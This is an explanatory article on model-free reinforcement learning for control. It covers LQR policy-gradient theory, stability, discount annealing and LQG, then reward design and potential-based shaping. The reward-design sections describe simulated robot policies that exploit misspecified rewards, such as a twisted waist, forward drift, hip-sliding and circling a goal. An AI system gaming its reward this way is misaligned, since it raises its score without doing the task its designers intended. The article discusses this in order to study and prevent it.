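# Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Control and Its Practical Risks

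## Controlling a system without a model of it

Model-free reinforcement learning is a family of methods for designing controllers by trial and error. An algorithm runs a controller on a system, such as a robot or a cooling plant, receives a score for the run, and changes the controller so that later runs score better. It never fits equations that predict how the system responds. Walking robots are the best-known application. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (Ter, Adetifa and Udekwe, 2025) lists MIT Cheetah, ANYmal and Cassie among the robots that walk or run using controllers trained this way.

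### The parts of a control problem

A two-wheeled balancing robot is a body standing on an axle, and it falls over without control. Here the robot is the *system*, which control engineers also call the plant. Its *state* is the set of numbers that, together with future commands and any disturbances, determines how it will move. In *Whleaper* (2025), a paper on a two-legged robot with wheels, the state used for balancing consists of position, speed, tilt and rate of tilt.

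A controller often has no direct access to the state. Sensors such as a gyroscope supply an *observation*, which contains noise and may be incomplete. The *action* is the command sent to the motors, and the *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions. "Policy" and "controller" mean the same thing (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*). For the balancing robot, a policy can be as small as four numbers, called gains. The controller multiplies each part of the state by its gain and sends the sum to the motors. A neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers, or parameters, can also serve as the policy.

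*Feedback* means that each action depends on the latest observation, which depends on earlier actions. Open-loop control instead uses a list of motor commands fixed in advance, so a balancing robot controlled this way would fall the first time it was pushed.

The designer also needs a number that measures how well the robot is doing. At each step, a *cost* might add the square of the tilt to the square of the motor command, so that leaning and using power both count against the policy. *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) uses a cost of this form to design the baseline controller for a real two-wheeled robot. A *reward* is a cost with the sign reversed. One run of the system under a policy is a *rollout*, and its score is the total cost or reward over its steps. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) describes the problem as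 a game in which the player picks a policy and a run length, hands both to a simulator or a physical system, and gets back the states, actions and rewards. A hundred rollouts of a thousand steps take a hundred thousand steps in total, and the aim is to find a good policy with as few steps as possible.

### Two ways to get the policy

One way to get a policy is to obtain a *model* first, meaning equations or a learned predictor of how the system responds to actions. An engineer can send varied commands to the motors, record the motion and fit equations to the data, though physics often supplies most of the equations. The engineer then calculates the policy from the model. In the balancing-robot paper just mentioned, the researchers simplified the equations of motion to a linear form and used them to compute the baseline controller.

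The controller can also be tuned without the equations. An engineer runs the robot with the present gains and adds up the cost, then raises the gain on tilt a little, runs it again, and keeps the change if the cost fell. Practical algorithms choose their changes far more carefully and alter all the parameters together, but they use the same kind of information: observations, actions and scores.

*Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (Sutton, Barto and Williams, 1991) describes this division in control engineering terms. An *indirect* method forms an explicit model and derives the control rule from it, while a *direct* method finds the control rule without a model. *Data-efficient Auto-tuning with Bayesian Optimization* (2018) makes the same distinction in the automatic tuning of industrial controllers, where the choice between the two approaches is older than reinforcement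 learning.

Sutton and his co-authors thought the choice between using a model and doing without one mattered little for linear tasks, where computing a controller from a model requires little processing, but mattered much more for nonlinear tasks, where it requires a lot. They also pointed to tasks where nobody can describe the desired motion in advance. A designer may be unable to specify the path of each limb of a walking robot, for example, but can require it to move forward, keep its balance and avoid damage. Recht reports a related argument, that finding a policy for one task is often easier than fitting a general-purpose model of the system, but he is sceptical of how well this works in practice.

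The wheeled robot Whleaper combines model-based and model-free control. Its designers treat it as a pendulum on wheels when it rolls, and compute the balancing controller from that model. They use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular model-free algorithm, for walking and jumping.

Recht notes that "model-free" almost always means only that the method has no model of how one state leads to the next. The designer still chooses the reward, the observations and the actions. The designer also decides what form the policy may take, which is a modelling assumption too.

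Many model-free methods learn a policy together with a *value function*, or *critic*, which predicts the total future score from a given state, or from a given state and action. With a critic, an algorithm can rate an action after a single step, without waiting for the rollout to finish. The method still counts as model-free because the critic predicts scores, not the system's next state.

Methods also differ in which data they can use. An *on-policy* method, such as PPO, learns only from rollouts of the current policy, while an *off-policy* method also learns from stored data that earlier policies produced. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) trained one off-policy method, soft actor-critic (SAC), on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. Their program stored up to 100,000 past steps and drew a few hundred at random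 for each update.

### Model-free learning inside a simulator

Much model-free training takes place in a simulator, which is itself a model, since it solves equations of motion that someone wrote down. The training is still called model-free because the term describes the algorithm, not the source of the data. The algorithm sends actions to the simulator and gets back observations and rewards, just as it would from hardware, and makes no other use of the equations. Vernade and her co-authors say that such work typically treats the simulator as part of the environment and does not use it for planning. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) makes the same point about its own method, which uses only samples from the simulated dynamics.

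Not everyone distinguishes model-free from model-based learning this way. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022), a survey, classifies learning from simulated data as model-based reinforcement learning. Some methods combine the two. Sutton's Dyna, described in the 1991 paper, applies one learning rule to both real experience and experience generated by a model, which it updates from the real data. Vernade and colleagues add that a large store of past steps can be read as a crude model. For a particular controller, the label is therefore less informative than two facts: whether the algorithm computed with a predictor of the system's response, and whether its data came from hardware or a simulator.

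Simulators can run in parallel and faster than real time, so according to *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*, years of training fit into hours or days with no hardware at risk. But if the simulated friction is wrong, the training data are wrong in the same way, and model-free updates do not correct them. The resulting difference between performance in simulation and on the real system is called the *sim-to-real gap*. An engineer who trains a model-free algorithm in a simulator therefore still relies on a model of the system, but its errors enter through the training data instead of the controller's design equations.

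### A test case with a known answer

For most tasks worth learning, nobody knows the best policy, so it is hard to measure how far a learned one falls short. The *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR) is an exception. "Linear" means that the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and action, apart from noise. "Quadratic" means that the quantity to be minimized is the sum of squared deviations from a target and squared control effort. When the weights are known, a short calculation gives the optimal controller exactly, and over a long horizon that controller is a fixed set of gains like those of the balancing robot.

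Researchers can therefore hide the weights from a learning algorithm, let it train, and compare its result with the true optimum. Recht argues for LQR as a baseline because a complicated method that does badly on a simple problem probably has a flaw. On one instance with only two state variables, his policy-gradient runs needed thousands of times as many samples as a simple fitted model. He also argues that the problem is relevant because many systems are close to linear over the range in which people operate them. This is true of a balancing robot near upright, but not of a robot whose feet strike the ground, because its equations change at every contact. A good result on LQR is therefore little indication of how well a method will work on the second kind of robot.

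### Two meanings of stability

Control engineers and machine-learning researchers both speak of stability, and they often mean different things.

*Closed-loop stability* is a property of the system running under its policy. *Stabilization Learning* (2026) defines it as the ability to return to an equilibrium after a disturbance, as when a balancing robot comes upright again after a push. Vernade and colleagues distinguish a weaker condition, in which a system that starts near its target stays near it, from asymptotic stability, in which it also converges to the target.

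*Training stability* is a property of the learning process. Training is stable when the policy improves steadily and does not collapse. The standard update for a critic can diverge when the critic is a neural network. SAC, for example, computes its critic's targets from a slowly changing copy of the critic, a feature its designers added to keep the learning steady. This feature does not directly help a robot keep its balance.

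An erratic training run may pass through a policy that balances the system well, while a smooth run may end in one that lets it drift away slowly. Short rollouts can hide this drift. If a temperature error grows by 1% at each step, it is only about a tenth larger after ten steps, which hardly affects the score, but after five hundred steps it is nearly 145 times its original size.

Recht simulated three heat sources that each warm up slightly faster than they shed heat. If a fitted model puts one source's growth factor just below 1 when it is actually 1.01, the resulting controller treats that source as self-correcting and cools it too little. Controllers that he computed by assuming the fitted models were exact frequently failed to stabilise the system. The model-free methods did worse, even with far more data. Neither approach by itself guarantees closed-loop stability, but a model at least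 lets the designer calculate how much error the controller can tolerate.

Vernade and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning is almost synonymous with seeking the optimum, while control engineers have historically put stability first. The usual learning objective contains no stability requirement. In a comparison of method families, Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic".

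### A short history

Engineers tuned controllers directly from measured performance long before machine learning took it up. *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) traces the practice to work from 1951 on self-optimising control of internal combustion engines, and to adaptive aircraft controllers later that decade. Practitioners liked it when they had only a poor model, but theorists mostly did not, because the optimisation problem is generally nonconvex, which makes guarantees hard to prove. Related techniques developed alongside it. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) describes extremum seeking, which adds a small probing signal to the input and needs no model. Iterative feedback tuning improves a controller over a sequence of experiments. Rastrigin, who probably made the earliest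 proposal for optimising by random perturbation, used an inverted pendulum as his main example.

Machine-learning researchers came to the problem from studies of animal learning. In the early 1980s Barto, Sutton and a colleague trained a program to balance a pole on a cart using only a failure signal, given when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track. Williams then developed REINFORCE, which uses sampled actions to estimate the direction in which to change a policy. Sutton and others extended this policy-gradient approach in 2000, and between 2015 and 2017 researchers adapted it to large neural networks in algorithms such as PPO. In his 2018 survey, Recht still called the control and reinforcement-learning communities "practically disjoint". He compared their methods on the same LQR problems, and the model-free ones performed poorly. Eight years later Vernade and colleagues,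 who come from both fields, still see a significant gap between them, although control researchers now use more data and reinforcement-learning researchers work more often on physical machines.

### The order of the work and its risks

To build a controller without a model of the system, an engineer first writes the task as a cost over policies, then chooses the reward and looks for what it leaves out. The engineer next chooses a method for estimating from trials how to change the policy, and estimates how many trials that will take. This estimate may show that fitting a model would be more efficient. The engineer then picks an algorithm, trains the policy, and repeats the training with different *seeds*, the numbers that fix a run's randomness, to find out how much of the result was luck. The policy then moves from simulation to the real system, where training may continue under restrictions.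 The engineer checks the policy before and during use, sometimes with a *safety filter*, a component that replaces any action that would take the system out of a safe set of states.

One risk of model-free reinforcement learning is the amount of data it needs. SAC took about 200,000 steps before the simulated Half-Cheetah ran, and Ter and colleagues report that millions of interactions are usually needed. On a real machine, that many interactions take time and cause wear.

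Training can also be unreliable. Recht and two co-workers ran a simple random search a hundred times on a simulated humanoid, changing only the random seed. Even with settings they thought were good, learning was slow in almost a quarter of the runs, and those runs produced some peculiar gaits.

The last risk is harm to the system or to people. A policy that is still learning has to try untested actions, and Ter and colleagues list collisions, falls and unsafe torques among the consequences. Adding a penalty for danger to the cost function does not remove the risk, since the policy can still violate the safety limit while it learns the penalty. Training in a simulator avoids that damage and makes data easier to collect, but the resulting policy is fitted to a simulated machine that differs from the real one.

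## Writing the control task as a cost over policies

Tuning a controller by trial is a search for the lowest point of a function whose input is a policy and whose output is the cost of running the system under it. Hu and colleagues write control design in general as

minimise J(K) over all K in 𝒦

where K holds the adjustable numbers of the policy, J(K) is the cost, and 𝒦 is the set of policies the designer allows, usually those that keep the system stable. When K holds the weights of a neural network, researchers know very little about the shape of J. For the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) they know a great deal, including why a search that only goes downhill ends at the best controller.

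### The linear quadratic regulator in full

In LQR the state x and the action u are lists of numbers, and the system moves according to

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ

The matrix A describes how the state changes when the controller does nothing, and B describes the effect of the action. The cost is

J = E [ Σₜ ( xₜᵀ Q xₜ + uₜᵀ R uₜ ) ]

The sum runs over all future steps, and E is an average over random starting states. The designer picks the matrices Q and R, which weight deviations and control effort. Both are positive definite, so every nonzero deviation and every nonzero action adds to the cost. The best policy for this problem is linear, u = −Kx, so it is enough to search over gain matrices K.

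Under such a policy the state obeys xₜ₊₁ = (A − BK) xₜ. It dies away from every starting point exactly when ρ(A − BK), the size of the largest eigenvalue of A − BK, is below 1. The allowed set is therefore

𝒦 = { K : ρ(A − BK) < 1 }

and outside it the cost is infinite. Inside it there is no need to add up an infinite series. Write xᵀP_K x for the total future cost from state x. That total equals the cost of the present step plus the total from the next state, which gives the Lyapunov equation:

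P_K = Q + KᵀRK + (A − BK)ᵀ P_K (A − BK)

A computer can solve this directly for P_K, and then J(K) = trace(P_K Σ₀), where Σ₀ is the average of x₀x₀ᵀ over the starting states. If random disturbances push the system at every step and the designer averages the cost over time, their covariance replaces Σ₀ and little else changes.

An engineer who knows A and B can find the best K directly by solving another matrix equation, the Riccati equation. A model-free algorithm must instead estimate the slope of J from rollouts. We first assume that the algorithm has the exact slope, so that any failure comes from the cost function and not from noise.

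### One state and one gain

Take a system with a single state that grows by 10% a step when left alone:

xₜ₊₁ = 1.1xₜ + uₜ, with u = −kx, x₀ = 1 and both weights equal to 1

The Lyapunov equation becomes P = 1 + k² + (1.1 − k)²P, so

J(k) = (1 + k²) / (1 − (1.1 − k)²)

for gains between 0.1 and 2.1. (With a delay of one step between sensing and acting, the range would shrink to 0.1 to 1.)

| Gain k | State multiplies each step by | Cost J |
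|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | infinite |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.47 |
| 0.703 | 0.397 | 1.774 (the minimum) |
| 1.1 | 0 | 2.21 |
| 2.0 | −0.9 | 26.3 |
| 2.69 | −1.59 | infinite |

A gain of 1.1 removes the whole deviation in one step, yet it costs more than the optimum because it uses more control effort.

Gradient descent replaces k with k − αJ′(k), where J′ is the slope and α is the step size. At k = 0.2 the slope is about −49.8. A step size of 0.01 moves the gain to 0.698, where the cost matches the minimum to three decimals. A step size of 0.05 from the same point moves it to about 2.69, even though the slope is exact. The state then changes sign and grows 1.59-fold at every time step, so after ten steps it is about a hundred times its original size.

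The formula for J gives about −5.4 at this gain, but this value is meaningless because the infinite sum that the formula evaluates no longer converges. A program that evaluated the formula without checking stability would record the divergent controller as the best one so far.

### Why descent finds the optimum

Textbook guarantees for gradient descent usually require a convex function, one whose value at the midpoint between two inputs is never above the average of its values at those inputs. LQR costs can be non-convex. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2019) proves that with three or more state variables, two gain matrices can both have finite cost while their average has infinite cost.

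An example with two states shows how this happens. Suppose there are two actions, each added directly to a different state, so the designer can produce any closed-loop matrix. One policy makes the next x₁ equal to 4 times the present x₂ and the next x₂ equal to zero, so both states are zero after two steps. A second policy swaps the roles of x₁ and x₂ and also brings both to zero after two steps. Averaging the two policies makes each next state twice the other present state, so if x₁ and x₂ start at the same nonzero value, both double at every step.

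Descent works anyway because the LQR cost has two other properties. One is *coerciveness*, meaning that J rises to infinity as K approaches the edge of the stable set or grows without limit. In the example, the cost is about 51 at k = 0.11 and about 505 at k = 0.101. All gains with a cost no higher than that of the starting gain therefore lie in a bounded region, some distance from the edge. Within this region, the slope changes at a rate of at most some constant L. Hu and colleagues show that a step size below 2/L never raises the cost. The next gain therefore stays in the region and is still stable, so the same reasoning applies to the following step. Because the bound L is only known to hold inside the region, their proof has to follow each step in short pieces to make sure it doesn't leave the region partway.

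Coerciveness keeps the system stable during the search, but it does not exclude a false optimum, a point where the slope is zero although better gains exist. *Gradient dominance* does. It states that

J(K) − J(K\*) ≤ ‖∇J(K)‖² / (2μ)

for some positive constant μ, where K\* is the best gain and ∇J is the slope in all directions at once. Where the slope is zero, the left side must be zero too. In the example μ is about 1.69, so a slope of size 0.1 means that the cost is within 0.003 of the minimum.

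The formula for the LQR slope shows where this property comes from:

∇J(K) = 2 [ (R + BᵀP_K B) K − BᵀP_K A ] Σ_K

Here Σ_K is the sum of xₜxₜᵀ along the rollout, averaged over the starting states. The bracket is zero only when K is the best action rule for one step, given that K also governs every later step. If no one-step change can improve a policy, the policy is optimal, by the standard argument of dynamic programming. The slope could also be zero because of Σ_K, if the rollouts never visit some directions of the state space. Fazel and colleagues therefore require starting states that vary in every direction, a requirement that an experimenter who always releases the robot from the same tilt does not meet. They note that random disturbances would serve as well.

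The two properties together give a rate. With a step size α of at most 1/L, Hu and colleagues obtain

J(Kₙ) − J(K\*) ≤ (1 − μα)ⁿ (J(K₀) − J(K\*))

so the excess cost shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step, and every gain along the way is stable. The guarantee is cautious. Starting from k = 0.2, L is about 1,011 and the largest step size it covers is about 0.001, a tenth of the one that worked above. The formula then promises a hundredfold reduction in excess cost within roughly 2,800 steps, while the actual descent takes about 130. L and μ also depend on A and B, which a model-free algorithm does not have, so in practice the engineer picks the step size by trial.

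Other search directions are less sensitive to this choice. Policy iteration, for example, replaces K with the gain that makes the bracket zero for the current P_K. Starting from k = 0.2, the gain moves to 0.930, then 0.723, then 0.704. This method needs more information than the slope, but Hu and colleagues point out that least-squares fits to data can supply it.

Fazel and colleagues also proved that descent reaches the optimum when the algorithm estimates the slope from rollouts, and that the number of rollouts needed grows only polynomially with the difficulty of the problem. This was the first such guarantee for policy gradients on LQR. The proof still assumes that the starting gain has finite cost.

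### What a short rollout hides

The argument from coerciveness uses the cost over an infinite future, but an experimenter can only measure a finite part of it. At k = 0.05 the example system is unstable, with the state growing by 5% each step, yet its cost over 20 steps is only about 59. The stable gain k = 2.09, which flips the sign of the state and shrinks its magnitude by 1% each step, has a cost of about 89 over the same 20 steps. The unstable controller therefore looks better in 20-step rollouts, but over 100 steps its cost is about 169,000, compared with about 234 for the stable one.

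Fazel and colleagues suggest replacing the infinite horizon with a finite one as the simplest way to drop the assumption of a stable start. This makes every cost finite, but it also removes the barrier at the edge of the stable set. The slope now gives the search a direction even from an unstable gain, but it can be too large for a step size that works elsewhere. At k = 0.05 the slope of the 20-step cost is about −1,400, so the step size of 0.01 that worked from 0.2 would move the gain to about 14.

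### Finding a first policy that stabilises the system

Descent on the true cost cannot begin at a gain that leaves the system unstable, because the cost there is infinite and has no slope. If the system is stable on its own, the engineer can start from K = 0. But a balancing robot falls over under K = 0, and finding gains that hold it up is most of the original problem. Fazel and colleagues left open how to find such gains.

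Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz (2021), in *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods*, answered it with a method they call *discount annealing*. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the cost at step t by γᵗ, so later costs count for less. For a linear system this is mathematically the same as leaving the cost alone and multiplying both A and B by √γ, which damps the motion. With enough damping any linear system is stable under K = 0. The method then goes as follows:

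1. Choose γ small enough that doing nothing has finite discounted cost.
2. Run gradient descent from the present gain until it is nearly optimal for this γ.
3. Raise γ until the discounted cost of that gain is between 2.5 and 8 times what it was, or until γ reaches 1.
4. Repeat from step 2, and stop after a final descent at γ = 1.

Step 3 can always make progress because an LQR gain that is nearly optimal for one amount of damping also stabilises a system with somewhat less damping.

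In the one-state example, doing nothing has finite cost for any γ below 0.826. Suppose the engineer starts at γ = 0.05. The best gain for that discount is only about 0.055, because future costs hardly count. With this gain, the state of the real system still grows by 4.5% a step. Raising γ to 0.73 makes the gain's discounted cost about 4.7 times as large, which is within the permitted range. Descent at γ = 0.73 leads to a gain of about 0.603, which stabilises the real system. Raising γ to 1 increases this gain's cost by only 9%, and a final descent ends at a gain of 0.703.

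Solving a single heavily discounted problem would not have been enough, and the kind of failure seen at γ = 0.05 can occur in other systems too. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a certain two-state system with any cost weights and any discount that makes doing nothing stable, some matrix B makes the discounted optimum unstable on the real system.

They also tested the method on a simulated cart-pole (a pole on a cart), where it never needed more than nine rounds in 20 trials. They then measured the largest ball of starting states from which each controller recovers. Training from the widest range of starts gave a radius of about 0.77, against 0.703 for the exact LQR controller of the linearised system and 0.506 for a controller designed for worst-case disturbances. This is probably because descent used the true nonlinear motion, while the other two designs used a linear approximation.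 With a slightly wider range of starts, around 0.75 instead of 0.7, some simulated runs diverged and left the method without a slope to follow.

The cart-pole result is weaker evidence for model-free learning than it looks, because the program computed its slopes by differentiating through the simulator's equations. The theory for nonlinear systems applies only near the equilibrium and also needs rollouts of an artificially damped system, which the researchers concede a physical machine may be unable to produce. On a linear system, the discounting affects only the scoring, so hardware rollouts would work in principle, but the machine itself is not damped and still falls over during the early rounds.

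Discount annealing as first proposed requires measurements of the whole state. *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2026) extends it to controllers that receive only an observation y = Cx and act by u = −Ky. This problem generally lacks gradient dominance, and the set of stabilising gains can be disconnected, with up to ⌈n/2⌉ pieces for a system with n states, one input and one output. In each round, the algorithm therefore descends only until the estimated gradient is small, rather than to the optimum, then raises γ by a factor that depends on the measured cost. When the cost is high, the gain is probably close to the edge of the stable set, so the increase is small. Stabilising the system only requires γ to reach 1 with the cost still finite, so the gain need not be close to optimal.

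The proof assumes that a single bound on the cost holds for every discount and at every nearly flat point where the search might stop. Without this bound, the increases in γ could keep shrinking, and γ might never reach 1. Zhang and colleagues verify the assumption only for a narrow class of single-input systems, with one unstable mode and sensors that measure along the direction in which the input pushes. In simulation, the method stabilised a three-state system from this class over 20 runs. It also stabilised a linearised cart-pole outside the class within 150 rounds in ten runs, though with gravity set to about a tenth of the Earth's. The method also requires that some fixed gain on the observations can stabilise the system, but some systems need a controller with memory.

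### Where the argument breaks beyond LQR

LQR minimises an average cost, and a controller that is good on average may be fragile. *H-infinity control* instead minimises the worst-case amplification of disturbances with limited total energy. *Mixed H2/H-infinity control* minimises an average-type cost subject to a limit on this amplification.

In the mixed problem, the cost is not coercive. It can stay finite at the edge of the allowed set, so a descent step can lower the cost and still break the robustness limit. Hu and colleagues report that plain gradient descent lacks the guarantee it has in LQR, but that steps along two modified directions, the natural gradient and the Gauss-Newton direction, stay inside the set if the step size is small enough. Both methods reach the global optimum, but at a slower overall rate than in LQR.

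In pure H-infinity control the cost is coercive but not smooth. It is a maximum over disturbance frequencies, and it has a kink wherever the worst frequency switches. The optimum often lies at such a kink, where the ordinary gradient does not exist. When the controller sees the full state, every point that is stationary in a generalised sense is a global minimum, and a method that combines gradients from a small neighbourhood of the current gain converges to a global minimum. As of the 2022 survey, nobody knew how many rollouts a model-free version would need.

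The *linear quadratic Gaussian* problem (LQG) is LQR with noisy, incomplete observations, and it is closer to what a robot with real sensors faces. The best controller has an internal state of its own, a running estimate of the system's state, so the search covers three matrices: one that updates the estimate, one that feeds in observations and one that turns the estimate into actions. Several of the LQR properties fail together:

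- The cost is not coercive. Measuring the internal state in ever smaller units sends some of the controller's numbers to infinity and leaves its behaviour and cost unchanged.
- The set of stabilising controllers can split into two pieces. This does little harm, since each piece contains the same controllers written in different coordinates.
- Gradient dominance fails, because the slope can be zero at a bad controller. Take a stable system and a controller whose internal state neither receives observations nor drives the motors. Connecting just one end changes nothing, so the slope is zero, even if a controller connected at both ends would do much better.

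*A Case Study on the Convergence of Direct Policy Search* identifies the missing coerciveness and the suboptimal stationary points as the two obstacles to a convergence proof. Until recently, it was also unknown whether any of those points were local minima, where no small change to the controller lowers the cost. Zheng and Tang (2026) prove in *No Spurious Local Minima in Full-Order Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* that none are if the controller has as many internal states as the system. Where the cost surface is too flat to reveal an improving change, adding an unconnected internal state with a randomly chosen decay rate produces a direction of downward curvature with probability one. They also give examples of suboptimal local minima for controllers with fewer internal states. An engineer working without a model may not know how many states the system has, and the theorem does not bound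 the time a search needs to escape the flat regions.

Another approach, taken in *On the Gradient Domination of the LQG Problem* (Fallah, Toso and Anderson, 2025), is to let the controller's action depend on the last p actions and observations instead of on an internal state. With an unlimited history, the problem becomes an LQR problem and gradient dominance holds again. A finite history leaves an error that shrinks geometrically as p grows.

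The result covers only history gains that correspond to a fixed gain on the state estimate, and it requires the noise to excite every direction of the closed-loop system. The model-free version also needs exact values of the cost and a matrix that specifies the permitted gains. Fallah and colleagues note that regression can estimate the underlying representation when measurements of the state are available, but an LQG controller does not have those measurements. They find a stabilising starting point with a form of discount annealing, which worked in a simulation of an unstable four-state system but has no proof.

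### Neural-network policies

None of these theorems applies to a neural network that controls a walking robot. They cover policies made of one or a few matrices and, except for the local result for discount annealing, only linear systems. No one has shown that the cost of a network policy is gradient dominated in general, so a training run that levels off may have stopped at a poor policy. Another difficulty, which also affects LQG controllers, is that many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Hu and colleagues list nonlinear systems and partial observation among the open challenges for the theory.

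The barrier at the edge of the stable set is usually missing as well. Network training typically uses rollouts of limited length, a discount factor, or both, so the score stays finite for some policies that make the state diverge. Because discounting is equivalent to damping the system, a finite discounted cost on a linear system guarantees only that √γ·ρ(A − BK) is below 1. With γ = 0.99, a common choice in reinforcement learning, the state can grow by about 0.5% a step without making the cost infinite. Over a thousand steps, that is about a 150-fold increase.

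## Choosing the reward and finding what it leaves out

In LQR, the cost function is given as part of the problem. For a walking robot or a cooling plant, the designer has to write the reward function, and training then increases the reward through any behaviour the system allows. If the designer leaves something out of the reward function, the policy's behaviour in that respect depends on side effects of the remaining terms.

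The training log may not show this. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, used PPO to train a simulated 1.91 m humanoid without a penalty on twisting the waist, following the settings of a robot that turns at its hips. The waist stayed twisted to its 45° limit on every step. Yet this policy looked better than a corrected one on both average reward (27.4 against 25.7) and how often the robot fell (2.8% against 5.3%).

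*Reward misspecification* means the score differs from what the designer wants. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that exploits this difference, raising the score without doing the task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes most practical rewards as hackable to some degree and treats this as a daily problem for practitioners.

### The usual terms and their weights

Rewards for legged robots are usually weighted sums. *NaviGait* (2025), a paper on a walking robot, uses seven terms: three reward the robot for following a reference motion, one penalises motor torque, and three penalise abrupt changes in the policy's output.

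The shape of a tracking term matters as well as its weight. Many designers use exp(−e²/σ²), where e is the error and σ sets the tolerance, because it is smooth and bounded. But the curve is flat at its peak, so a robot told to stand still loses little reward by drifting slowly. With σ = 0.5 m/s, a robot drifting at 0.2 m/s still gets 85% of the tracking reward. Suppose drifting forward also makes balancing slightly easier, which adds 0.8 points per m/s. Near zero, the tracking loss grows with the square of the speed while the benefit grows linearly, so the best speed is about 0.1 m/s. Bora's humanoid did creep forward whenever the command was zero. A penalty of 1.5 times the speed, applied only on that command, cut the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

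Designers often add penalties after seeing what a policy does without them. In early attempts at training a four-legged robot, described in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), the policy drove joints to their limits for single time steps, and the calves scraped the ground when the robot walked backwards. The researchers added a large penalty for reaching the joint limits and another for calf contact, and they penalised the force on the feet to protect the hardware. A penalty only reduces the reward for a violation, so a policy may still violate a limit if doing so earns more reward elsewhere. The alternative is to impose the limit as a constraint.

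The weights determine how the terms trade off. In the one-state LQR system xₜ₊₁ = 1.1xₜ + uₜ, the best gain with equal weights was 0.70. Weighting control effort ten times as heavily lowers it to 0.37, and the state then shrinks by 27% a step instead of 60%. Any positive weights give a stable controller in this system, but there is no such guarantee for a walking robot's reward. If it penalizes effort too heavily, the best policy may be to stand still.

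Multiplying the whole reward by a constant doesn't change the best policy, but it can affect training. SAC adds a bonus for randomness in its actions, so the scale of the reward determines how much that bonus counts. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) used SAC to train a small four-legged robot directly on hardware. The robot learned poorly with the reward at its original scale and consistently after they multiplied it by 100.

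Termination rules are part of the reward too. Designers usually end a rollout when the robot falls. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Finds A Way* that this helps because the algorithm judges each action by the reward that follows it. If a robot walked well for ten seconds, then fell and thrashed on the ground, the reward it lost for wasted energy would also count against the good steps. But the rule can keep the algorithm from finding unexpected solutions. When researchers removed the height limit from a simulated humanoid, it dropped to the ground at once and slid along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the floor.

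Ending a rollout early also changes which policy is best. If the net reward is −0.5 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, staying upright forever gives a return of −50, and a policy that falls immediately avoids nearly all of that penalty. A common remedy is to add a bonus for each step spent upright. A bonus of 1 per step adds up to a discounted total of 100, and the robot can collect it by standing still, so the reward for walking has to be large enough to justify the risk of a fall.

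### A progress bonus that stops the robot arriving

A robot rewarded only at its goal may never get there by chance, and then it learns nothing about which actions help. *Reward shaping* adds intermediate rewards to guide it.

Suppose reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the rollout. The designer adds 1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step back, with a discount factor of 0.99. A robot that steps forward and back for ever earns

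1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

A robot that starts five steps away and walks straight to the goal earns only 14.5. The finishing reward would have to exceed about 49 to make arriving the better choice, or nearly 500 with a discount factor of 0.999. A program learning to ride a bicycle in 1998 had a flaw of this kind. It was rewarded for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles.

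Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the added reward and gave a form that avoids them. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number that is higher in more promising states. For each move from state s to state s′, the added reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole rollout, the amount added for arriving in a state cancels against the amount subtracted for leaving it:

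Σₜ γᵗ [ γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ] = −Φ(s₀)

This requires Φ to be bounded if the rollout never ends, and to be zero in any state that ends a rollout, including a fall. The total added reward then depends only on the starting state s₀, which the policy cannot influence. Every policy's score changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

In the example, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the goal. From five steps away, a step forward now adds 1.04, standing still adds 0.05 and a step back subtracts 0.94, so the robot gets useful information at once. The totals are:

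| Behaviour from five steps away | Finishing reward only | With the +1 bonus | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 9.6 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Step forward and back for ever | 0 | 50.3 | 5.0 |
| Stand still for ever | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

Shaping adds 5 to every row, and walking to the goal stays ahead by 9.6.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a bad policy optimal in some system unless the designer knows more about how the system behaves. An engineer without a model will find this hard to rule out.

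The guarantee concerns the best policy, but training may stop at a worse one. Shaping can help training find a better policy. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several algorithms that learn a value for each action, shaping has the same effect on the updates as using the potential to set the initial values. A good potential therefore gives these algorithms a good first guess at the values.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of humanoid running, reports that most successful robot learning has nevertheless used simpler shaping terms without the guarantee. The theorem also does not apply to penalties for effort or rough motion, which are meant to change which policy is best.

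In a locomotion task, the designer can also make the penalty for a step back equal to the reward for a step forward. The Open Ant's reward is the distance it moves in a chosen direction, counted as negative if it moves the opposite way. The chosen direction reverses when the robot leaves a circle of 0.3 m radius, so nobody has to carry it back to the start. With this reward alone, SAC produced a walking policy on the physical robot in all five 80-minute trials.

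### Policies that exploited a reward or a simulator

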